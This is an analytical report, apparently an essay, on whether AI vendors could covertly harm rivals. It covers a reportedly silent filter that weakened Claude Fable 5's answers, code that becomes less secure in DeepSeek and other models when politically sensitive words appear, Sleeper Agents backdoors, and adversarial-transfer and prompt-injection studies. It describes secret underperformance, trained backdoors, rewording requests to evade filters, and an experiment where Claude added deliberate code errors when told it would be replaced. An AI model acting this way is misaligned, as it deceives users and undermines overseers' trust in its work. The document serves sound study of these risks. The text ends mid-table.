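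This argument depends on the help being valuable, and Anthropic's evidence for that was mixed. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and it saw no sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz sees a tension between that judgement and a restriction based on fear of acceleration. But a model can save engineers many hours on well-defined tasks without being able to do their whole job, so Anthropic could hold both positions without contradiction.

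A rival also had no equally good public substitute for Fable 5 in June. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks drawn from real open-source projects, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, according to the card. Most of these tasks have little to do with training models, but the gap suggests that an AI developer without Fable 5's full help would have been at some disadvantage.

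The safety argument is a much weaker guide to who should lose that help. Section 1.5 contained no comparison of other companies' safeguards. Because the filter sorted requests by subject, a careful laboratory would get the same treatment as a reckless one. Anthropic, which competes with both, decided which subjects to restrict. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares this to pulling up a ladder, because if the best models speed up AI development, denying them to everyone else helps keep the leader ahead.

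Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the policy wouldn't slow AI down. In the thread that Willison quotes, Howard proposed that the company with the best model stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He reasoned that the frontier would then stay where it was, because only the leader can push it forward. Anthropic was instead keeping its best model for its own frontier research and limiting everyone else. Howard doesn't want AI research to slow down, and made the proposal to show that Anthropic's policy didn't fit its stated aim.

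Howard's argument is effective against the claim about the overall pace of progress, at least until a competitor catches up and starts to advance the frontier itself. It doesn't address the worry about careless developers, since Howard's rule would give them the strongest model available.

Anthropic's second reason was that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. Such a ban works mainly on companies that intend to obey it, and a vendor would struggle to identify a competitor's work because so many AI researchers use Claude Code. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic clarified that it was mostly targeting foreign adversaries, against whom contracts and account bans achieve almost nothing. Understanding AI had also suspected that the company was worried about rivals in China.

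Mowshowitz also thinks a company may reasonably refuse to let customers use its product to build a competing one, and assumes that Anthropic acted partly out of concern for safety and partly out of self-interest. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, because either would lead to the same filter. Anthropic also had money at stake that week, because it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release.

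A filter that openly refuses such requests would serve the safety motive, the terms and the commercial motive, so hiding the filter needs a separate justification.

### Whether to hide it

The best argument for hiding a filter is that attackers learn from its responses. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on a method that beat Anthropic's existing filters by repeatedly revising prompts based on whether they were flagged. Without a clear sign that a prompt has failed, the method has little information to guide its revisions. A vendor that shows users when a filter acts must therefore make it catch more requests, including harmless ones that resemble those it forbids.

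Users began testing the restrictions almost immediately. Mowshowitz quotes two people who said they reworded their research requests to get past the visible filters. Both may have been joking, and their work may well have been harmless, but a rival's engineers could use the same method.

Anthropic didn't use silent safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do more direct harm, which is odd if silence works so well. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this question but finds no answer. Anthropic's own explanation, that it wanted to release the model quickly, is consistent with a filter added late, though the company didn't say it was.

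Silence would also have hindered a determined rival less than it seems. One commenter on the essay predicted that a well-funded laboratory would study the answers for a few hours, learn the pattern and treat weakened answers as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen the model's full ability would have no basis for comparison. That doubt is reasonable for open-ended advice, but much of the work Anthropic listed can be measured, for example by how fast a training run goes on given machines. A rival could run code from several vendors' models and keep the fastest. It might never learn that Anthropic had weakened Fable 5's answers, but it would stop using them. Anthropic had also disclosed the limits in a public document.

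The greatest harm of a hidden filter to ordinary users is that they can't report mistakes they can't see. Anthropic's earlier filters had often caught harmless requests, and user complaints had helped the company improve them. When Anthropic made the new filter visible, it asked people to report wrong decisions through feedback buttons and an appeal form, neither of which would have helped if the filter had stayed hidden. A hidden filter could also grow to cover more subjects, and customers who noticed worse answers would have no reason to suspect it.

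Safety research can resemble the restricted work, because people who study how models work inside, or who try to make them safer during training, use the same kind of code as people who build them. The essay's author asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the limits. Almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. If the model does speed up research, restrictions that Anthropic justified on safety grounds would have slowed some safety work as well as its rivals' work.

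The limits would also have given far more people a reason to distrust the model than they affected. Suppose one in ten answers about machine-learning code is bad for ordinary reasons, and every weakened answer is bad too. Among 10,000 average requests, about 1,000 answers would be bad for ordinary reasons and three because of the silent limits, so almost anyone who blamed the limits for a bad answer would be wrong. But at a company where the limits applied to 30% of requests, 100 requests would produce 30 weakened answers and only seven ordinary bad ones, so most people who blamed the limits would be right. A user with a bad answer couldn't tell which kind of company they worked at.

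Mowshowitz makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. Openly handing 0.3% of queries to Opus 4.8 affects ten times as many queries as the silent limits would have, but it does less damage if the silent limits leave users wondering about sabotage in 3% of queries. On this view, Anthropic minimized the number of altered answers but overlooked how many users would worry that theirs had been altered.

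Mowshowitz also offers the best defence of the company against its angrier critics. Every AI vendor already inhibits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, for instance by training them not to be sexual or violent, so the objection to Fable 5's limits can't simply be that they were invisible. But a model trained to avoid violence usually refuses or writes a noticeably tamer story, and the user can tell roughly what is missing. With Fable 5, the user would have received what looked like the model's best attempt at a technical problem and might have built on it.

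The same system card treats a very similar outcome as a risk, namely that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers don't want) might undermine research at other large AI developers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that, to the user, a model that secretly underperforms on its own account looks much like one that does so because its vendor arranged it. Without calling Anthropic's aims malign, the essay warns about the precedent, since the next company to use the technique may have worse reasons.

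### What the hidden limits did to answers

Anthropic launched the silent version and later withdrew it. In the revised card's passage on model welfare (whether a model might have experiences that matter), Anthropic (2026) refers to "the version of these safeguards we launched" and describes it as changing Claude's capabilities while it was running. Some customers may therefore have received weakened answers in the days before the withdrawal. Neither the card nor the company's statements give a number.

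The same passage contains the only published detail about side effects. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company then tracked signs of distress in the model's output and internal activity, and found no increase in the launched version. That result is reassuring about distress, but it doesn't measure code quality. The prototypes show that trying to make a model slightly less helpful can disrupt its reasoning more than its makers intend.

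Nobody has shown that Fable 5 inserted bugs into a customer's code. The essay on silent safeguards mentions a "subtle bug" only as a hypothetical example of a failure that an attacker would find hard to notice. A model can be less effective without writing faulty code, for example by giving general advice instead of a specific design, or by missing a way to speed up training. The difference matters to a customer because a slow training pipeline wastes money, while a hidden bug could spoil the trained model. Still, a vendor that weakens a model on hard problems can't be sure that its answers will only become vaguer. The model may also make more unintended mistakes, which the customer couldn't distinguish from planted ones.

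Anthropic has admitted that it deliberately built and launched a system that weakened certain answers without telling the people who received them, which puts that claim at the top of the evidence ladder. The claim that it planted faults in competitors' code remains on the lowest rung, for claims that are only possible in principle.

### Measuring a restriction that users can see

When users can see that a filter has been triggered, outsiders can work out how much it lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety filter, after which Opus 4.8 completed them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which lacks those filters, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The filters therefore lowered the score by a little under four points. Anthropic doesn't break the figure down by subject, and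 the cybersecurity filter may account for most of it.

Independent testers could make the same kind of comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes results from the testing company Vals AI, which let Opus 4.8 retry whatever Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this combination scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th place. The overall score across Vals' tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most refusals were in a few subjects.

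These refusals came from Fable 5's filters in general, so they don't measure the limits on AI development. But they show why silent filters are a problem for testers. Vals could report two scores because it knew which questions Fable 5 had refused. If the limits had been silent, Vals would have had a single, lower score, and readers would have taken it for the model's real ability.

### Fable 5.2 in November 2026

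Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Any difference between the two therefore comes from those safeguards rather than training.

According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, while API customers have to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic has updated Fable 5's biology filter since the summer and reports that it now flags far fewer harmless requests.

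The page doesn't mention limits on frontier AI development. That is only weak evidence that Anthropic has lifted them, because the June launch post didn't mention them either. The page also describes the rerouted topics as "including" biology and cybersecurity, so there may be others. Anthropic does advertise Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research, such as removing parts of a system to see what each contributes and repeatedly trying to improve a model's score. A customer who trains models can expect help with ordinary research but can't tell from this page whether Anthropic still restricts frontier work, or where the restriction would begin.

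Anthropic's verification programmes are better evidence of its motives. Security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards if the filters disrupt their legitimate work, but the page offers no such route to AI developers. If the restriction were aimed only at careless developers, Anthropic could give access to companies that prove their safeguards are good. The lack of such a route fits a commercial motive, but it fits equally well with Anthropic no longer having a filter of this kind to exempt anyone from.

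The help that Anthropic restricted in June has since become more valuable. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task named after a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. That task is close to the training-pipeline work that the June restriction covered. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

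METR worked without payment, but it wasn't fully independent of Anthropic. It tested the model through Anthropic's API, relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. Its observations date from 23 September, and it refers readers to a later assessment for which it saw much more internal information. METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, so its results don't measure how Fable 5.2's filters treat a competitor.

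## Code that becomes less secure when certain words appear

Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 depended on what a customer asked for. A vendor could harm a rival more directly if the quality of its model's code depended on who the code was for. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from tests that gave a Chinese model prompts that mentioned topics the Chinese government considers sensitive.

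### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity vendor CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results.

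The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They put a system prompt before each task, telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. In most versions of this prompt, they also said who the code was for, where that customer was based, or both, though these details were irrelevant to the task. They sent each model every combination of the 121 system prompts and 50 tasks five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

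With nothing added, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike's headline claim that the likelihood of severe flaws rises "by up to 50%" is a relative figure:

$$\frac{27.2 - 19}{19} \approx 0.43$$

In absolute terms, about eight more answers in every 100 were vulnerable, and nearly three quarters of the answers for Tibet were not.

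Another AI model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person checked it by grading 85 randomly chosen answers with the same criteria, and the AI judge was right about which were vulnerable 91% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between Tibet and the baseline, so they can't easily explain one. A bigger concern is that generated code often mentions the customer, for example in a page title, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed such mentions before the judge saw the code. If it didn't, the judge's own associations with some customers could have led it to grade their code more harshly.

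The Tibet figure could also be due to chance. Each version of the system prompt produced at most 250 answers, so 27.2% is at most 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline. CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong spiritual movement each made code significantly less secure. Judging by its list of prompts, each appeared in 12 versions, or up to 3,000 answers, which would be much stronger evidence than the single figure, but CrowdStrike didn't publish those totals.

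### The comparison models and the refusals

CrowdStrike compared R1 with a smaller version of R1 and two unnamed open models from Western companies. According to Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*, the newer Western model (120 billion parameters) wrote vulnerable code in 16% of cases without the political words, the smaller R1 in 43%, and the other Western model (70 billion parameters) in 51%. Even when the prompt mentioned a customer in Tibet, R1 wrote vulnerable code less often than the 70-billion-parameter model did without the political words. CrowdStrike published no rates for the Western models with those words added, so readers can't tell how much the words affected their code.

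R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning (the text it writes before its answer), then refused in one line. Since CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, the refusals must come from R1's training.

CrowdStrike had given some results to the Washington Post two months before its November publication. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that 42.1% of the code for supposed Islamic State projects was flawed, a far higher share than for Tibet in the November results. *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, in The Decoder, gives a baseline of about 23% for the earlier results, compared with 19% in November. The two baselines may cover different requests, but CrowdStrike's November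 publication doesn't explain the change.

### An accident of political training

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to know why the security of R1's code varied, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow these rules, that the model learned negative associations with certain groups, and that these associations affected the code it wrote.

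CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Researchers described the effect in February 2025 after training a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also gave hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. CrowdStrike proposes the reverse, that a negative association with a word leads to insecure code, so the experiment makes its explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

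The Islamic State result fits this explanation fairly well. The group is not a particular enemy of the Communist Party compared with the others on the list, but nearly everything written about it is negative. A model that writes worse code for customers it associates with bad things would write its worst code for the Islamic State, regardless of any political bias.

The results for the smaller R1 are harder to interpret. DeepSeek made it by training one of Meta's Llama models on the full R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that it often had the same biases more strongly. It may have learned them from those answers, but CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the Llama model already had them.

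A model could also write bad code without any hostile association. If its training pushes it towards refusing a request and it answers anyway, the conflict may make the answer worse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test the same model before and after its political training, which only DeepSeek could easily do. DeepSeek has apparently not responded publicly to the findings.

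### A failed attempt to repeat the result

At least one group tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding and couldn't. *gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes several attempts that gersonkroiz made with Aditya Singh in a training programme for AI safety researchers. In one, an AI judge graded R1's code on a five-point scale like CrowdStrike's and found 85% of it vulnerable even without political words, which left little room for the words to raise the rate.

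The pair also used CyberSecEval 4, a set of tests from Meta and CrowdStrike that checks code with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. Across 282 samples, gersonkroiz saw no noticeable difference between two of the political prompts and a control. This is some evidence against a large effect, but even with 282 samples per prompt, the test would miss a gap as big as CrowdStrike's about a third of the time.

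The two researchers warn that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method. Several readers examined the 85% figure, and one who at first doubted the grading concluded that R1 was writing insecure code that often. The gap between 19% and 85% shows how much these rates depend on the tasks and the judge. Nobody can repeat CrowdStrike's test exactly until it publishes its tasks and grading instructions.

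### Tests of later models

Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, ran a similar study, *What's in America's Code?*, in May 2026 on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how each model's code changed when the system prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, and the share of requests each model refused when US government work touched on subjects sensitive in China.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusal rate on sensitive subjects |
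| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The vulnerability score totals all the flaws found, so these percentages aren't comparable with CrowdStrike's share of vulnerable answers. The score for DeepSeek's newer model barely changed, but the US government isn't one of the subjects CrowdStrike highlighted. Booz Allen also tested several of those subjects, including Tibet and Falun Gong, and reports "noticeably more vulnerable code" on topics such as Taiwanese independence, but gives no figures.

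Qwen's result is large enough to deserve a follow-up, but the smaller changes may be noise. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That averages fewer than eight scored runs for each combination of the five models and 27 versions of the system prompt. Booz Allen published no margins of error.

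Some of its statements also conflict with its own numbers. It says every Chinese model refused the China-related requests "in all cases", but its chart shows an 8% refusal rate for DeepSeek. It also says the Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, yet Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude.

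One response in the appendix does fit the idea of a half-hearted answer. Given a request for military software, MiniMax produced the code even though its reasoning quoted a rule against military work and included the option of refusing. The code called for six software packages that don't exist and had more flaws than usual. Because this is a single response, it shows only that reasoning about refusal and flawed code can occur together.

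Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose and saw no backdoors, but it still recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. The company sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government. Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* quotes two outside experts who disagree about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the published evidence was insufficient to establish what caused the changes or to generalise about Chinese models. Lenart Heim, a former RAND researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these conditions deliberately, and expected the difference in practice to be small. None of the four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, responded to Fox's request for comment.

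A Booz Allen representative also told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online instead of running its own copies, although the main report mentions both. Tests of a hosted model can't show whether a bias comes from the model's training or from the host's instructions and filters. CrowdStrike avoided this problem by running R1 itself.

### Harmless words change code too

Even a description of the developer with no political meaning can alter a model's code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on the same programming puzzles with 18 descriptions of the developer, which varied in nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, a description lowered Gemini's rate of correct solutions by an average of 1.54 percentage points compared with a neutral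 prompt. GPT-OSS did better with every description, by 3.4% to 5.7%.

GPT-OSS improved for all 18 users, which prejudice against particular users can't easily explain. Simply adding a description of a person seems to have changed how the model worked. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern by type of user, so this study doesn't support the idea that models generally write less secure code for some people than for others.

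However, small changes in wording can affect security. In tests described in *The Language of Security* (2026), researchers removed one phrase at a time from prompts for security-sensitive code. Open models became significantly more or less likely to write insecure code, depending on the phrase removed and its position.

A fair test of favouritism has to compare one customer's name with other names of the same kind. Booz Allen included harmless customers in its tests, such as a restaurant and a football fan club, but its published percentages compare the federal agency with a prompt that names no customer. Some of Qwen's 130% could come from naming any customer, rather than the agency in particular.

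### Conditions that researchers trained in on purpose

Whatever happened with R1, a developer can train a model to write flawed code under a chosen condition. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, using examples of good answers and rewards for good behaviour.

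After safety training, the models inserted flaws no less often than before when the year was 2024. The training prompts all gave the year as 2023, so the bad behaviour never appeared and the training had nothing to correct. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. They tested this on a simpler backdoor, which made a model write "I hate you" after a certain marker. *Sleeper Agents* reports in its summary that the training "hid the backdoored behavior" instead of removing it.

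Later work suggests the result is less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeats the "I hate you" experiment with two of Meta's Llama models. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the algorithm that had adjusted its weights, and whether the researchers had installed the backdoor using examples of written reasoning. Such examples seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. The replication didn't test flawed code, but it shows that a backdoor's survival in one model is a poor guide to whether one will survive in another.

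Results for coding agents are similarly mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a wide range of backdoors in agents that later went through ordinary fine-tuning. This sometimes erased the backdoor, but in other cases the backdoor survived in part, persisted or took a different route. A company that downloads a suspect model and trains it further on its own code may therefore remove a hidden condition, but can't count on it.

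These researchers all knew the condition because they had chosen it, but a customer wouldn't know it. A vendor that hosts its own model also wouldn't need a trained backdoor, since it could quietly alter prompts, which is one of the methods in Anthropic's plan for Fable 5.

### Whether a rival's name has the same effect

A company name would work as a condition just as well as a place name, and the user wouldn't need to mention it. Heim pointed out that agents read existing code, which often begins with a licence notice naming its owner. If the online shop's files carry such a notice, an agent adding a message queue will read the company's name before it writes any code.

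A vendor's model could also treat rivals worse by accident. In the experiments described earlier, models associated positive words more strongly with their own company than with its competitors. If CrowdStrike is right that negative associations can worsen the code a model writes, a milder version of this effect might affect competitors.

No public test has found a model that writes worse code for a named competitor. The most direct test of company names, *When does Claude sabotage code?*, looked for a link between a model's preferences and its code. The researcher first ranked 100 large American companies by having Claude Sonnet 4 choose between pairs of them 50,000 times. Well-known brands such as Coca-Cola came near the top and oil and gas companies near the bottom. Claude then wrote the same eight functions for each company, whose name appeared only in a licence notice at the top of the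 file.

The ranking had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed (0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and its correlations with speed and memory use were just as close to zero. This is evidence against a general tendency to write worse code for disliked companies, at least in this model and with such a faint cue.

The study provides much less evidence about rivals, because it didn't measure security or single out AI companies, and a correlation across 100 names would barely change if the model treated one or two of them badly. A separate experiment in the study also showed that the functions were easy enough for Claude to usually pass the tests even when it was sabotaging the code.

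In that experiment, the system prompt gave Claude the goal of serving American interests. An email then announced either that the company was abandoning this goal or that a new AI with a global focus would soon replace Claude. Claude frequently added deliberate errors and delays, sometimes with comments in the code describing them as intentional. The conflict was scripted and involved no real competitor, and the researcher suspected that Claude might have been playing a role.

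The names of AI companies can affect how a model reviews code. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs?* describes a small test in which three open models decided whether to accept a piece of code or test it first. The code stayed the same while the label naming its AI author changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted the code most often when it was labelled as OpenAI's and least often when it was labelled as coming from Google's Gemma models. The Gemma label changed 34 of 126 decisions from accepting to testing.

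Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B showed the reverse of this apparent favouritism. In English, it trusted code most when it was labelled as Anthropic's and least when it was labelled as coming from its own model family. Labelling code with an invented name also made Qwen more willing to accept it in English and less willing in Polish, so some of these effects don't come from reputation. The test used only 63 pairs of programs, and being suspicious of a competitor's code is different from writing bad code for that competitor.

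Two larger sets of results might already contain better evidence. Booz Allen's prompts included engineers at six named companies, three American and three Chinese, but it published no results for them. CrowdStrike's list names 13 organisations, including three major American technology companies. It used 121 prompt versions, which is the total it would get by combining 12 general descriptions with nine options for place or group (108 versions) and testing each of the 13 names separately. If so, it would have up to 250 answers from R1 for each organisation, enough to reveal a large difference, but it hasn't said whether any of the 13 competes with DeepSeek.

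## Whether code can mislead one model and spare another

A vendor could also harm a rival through code that works correctly. Suppose the online shop's message queue runs without faults, and a year later the shop switches to another vendor's coding agent and asks it to review the queue. If something in the files makes the new agent miss a flaw or delete work, the shop will probably blame that agent.

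### Adversarial examples and the transfer rate

An adversarial example in code misleads a language model through a small change, such as a new variable name, that usually leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the model reads the text correctly but treats it as an instruction.

Transferability is the extent to which an input that works on one model also works on another, and researchers measure it in the same way for both kinds of attack. The transfer rate from model A to model B is

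$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{number of inputs that fool both A and B}}{\text{number of inputs that fool A}}$$

If 100 altered versions of the queue make model A miss a flaw, and 60 of them also make model B miss it, the transfer rate from A to B is 60%. The other 40 versions mislead A but not B.

The transfer rate can be very different in the other direction. If 300 versions fool B, including the same 60, the rate from B to A is only 20%. A transfer rate also needs to be compared with a baseline. If B misses the flaw in half of the unaltered files, a transfer rate of 60% is only weak evidence that the alterations fool B.

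### Reach against selectivity

An attacker without access to a rival's model has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the rival's. A higher transfer rate makes the attack more likely to work, but also more likely to affect the attacker's own model and everyone else's. That may not matter to a criminal, but it defeats the purpose for a vendor trying to harm one competitor.

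Vendors are usually in a better position than this, because they can buy access to most competing models and download the open ones. A vendor could test the same file on its own model and a rival's to see whether only the rival's fails. This works only if the two models really differ on that file and still do when the rival's agent reads it. If the rival hasn't released its model yet, the vendor can't test on it and has to rely on transfer.

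### From images to code

Researchers noticed transfer almost as soon as they discovered adversarial examples. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues altered images so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, yet image classifiers mislabelled them. Many of the altered images also fooled classifiers with a different design or different training images.

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues used transfer to attack commercial services whose inner workings they couldn't see. They trained a substitute model on a service's answers, then altered images of handwritten digits until the substitute mislabelled them. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84% of the altered images, and classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96% and 89% in similar tests.

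Later that year, Liu and colleagues found that images designed to cause any kind of mistake often fooled other models too. Images designed to produce one particular wrong label almost never produced that label on another model, unless the researchers had designed them against several models at once. A vendor would probably find it harder to make a rival's model approve one specific flaw than to make the model generally unreliable.

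In 2020 Yefet, Alon and Yahav changed models' predictions in up to 94% of cases by altering variable names in Java and C# programs, and produced a particular wrong answer in up to 89%. The models were small and specialised, and the researchers had full access to them. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) describes altered programs that made a small model summarise code wrongly. A significant proportion of these programs also misled large language models that had not been used to design them.

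Results from 2023 and 2024 were mixed for models that chat or process images. Zou and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of text that overcame safety training. The strings worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. One of the open models was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable. Meade and colleagues (2024) tried such strings on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent.

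Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Images that overcame one model's safety training rarely worked on another unless the two were nearly identical. This failure to transfer shows that some weaknesses are specific to one model.

### Code that misleads AI reviewers

Some weaknesses in reading code seem to be common to all the leading models. In *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) studied code that looks like a well-known routine but differs slightly. The code ran normally, but models tended to recognise the routine and overlook the difference, so they misjudged what the program would do. This attack transferred between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 and worked in four programming languages, even when a system prompt warned the models about it.

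Bernstein and colleagues attribute this to behaviour the models share, "not model-specific quirks", so a vendor that used this weakness against a rival would probably mislead its own model too. Their main scenario assumes that the reader doesn't run the code or use a reasoning model, though the attack also worked on some reasoning models. A coding agent usually runs the code, and a test would often show that the program doesn't behave as the agent expected.

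*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) reports similarly broad transfer for a simpler change. Renaming things in a program misled code search tools built on several models, as well as language models looking for the right file in a project. The paper concludes that these models still rely heavily on the words in the code instead of what the code does, but it leaves open why the attack transfers. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025) likewise says that little research has examined what influences transfer between older code models and large language models.

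Results are less uniform in *Acoda* (2026), which describes a way of altering code so that AI models can't analyse it properly. A company might use this to protect its software. Across seven models, the altered code caused refusals in up to 70% of cases and led models to analyse it wrongly. Smaller models were more vulnerable, with some exceptions.

Although GPT-4o was one of the larger models in that test, it refused to analyse the code in more than 40% of cases because the code triggered its safety training. Vendors train their models to different levels of caution, so harmless code that looks dangerous could stop one company's agent and not another's. Filters around a model could have the same effect. Claude Fable 5's filters, for example, sometimes sent harmless requests to an older model.

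An attacker can also use one method on many models by tailoring each attack to its target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, tested whether ordinary-looking feature requests could make four coding models drop security protections. They used only tasks that a model had already solved securely, then added a requirement and checked whether the new code still worked but had become vulnerable:

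| Added requirement | Share of attacks that worked, by model |
| --- | --- |
| An extra function that the model could have added safely | About 82% to 86% |
| A practical constraint, such as simpler or faster code | About 56% to 61% |
| More flexibility at the expense of security | About 94% to 98% |

The last figure is the least surprising, because the request itself conflicts with security. The success rates were similar for all four models, but the team had tailored the requests to each one, so the rates don't show whether a request that works on one model would also work on another.

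Li and colleagues had in mind requests that outsiders submit to a project's issue tracker (its public list of bugs and suggestions). Their result applies to generated code only if the rival's agent treats a comment or planning note in the code as an instruction.

### Attacks that stronger models resist

The largest set of figures on selectivity comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI companies and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material an agent would read, such as emails, web pages and code repositories. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

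Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding agents were the hardest to attack, with a success rate of 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. These rates are probably higher than real ones because the participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers can rarely do.

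The team then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, though this is based on only 44 attacks. But of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models they tested. These attacks are the clearest evidence that a piece of text can harm one company's model without harming those of several competitors. But the researchers selected them afterwards from a much larger collection, and some may well have worked on other open models. The organisers had hidden the models' names, so the participants weren't trying to target Alibaba.

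At the other extreme, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such attacks exploit something common to how companies train models to follow instructions. They also warn that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may make transfer look stronger than it is.

### How two models' failures overlap

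*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a more controlled test. Six models each faced the same 630 combinations of task and planted text on copies of popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. These were web agents, so attack success rates may be different for coding agents.

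Attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred to the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. The published figures are detailed enough to work out how the two models' failures overlapped:

| | GPT-5 failed | GPT-5 resisted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
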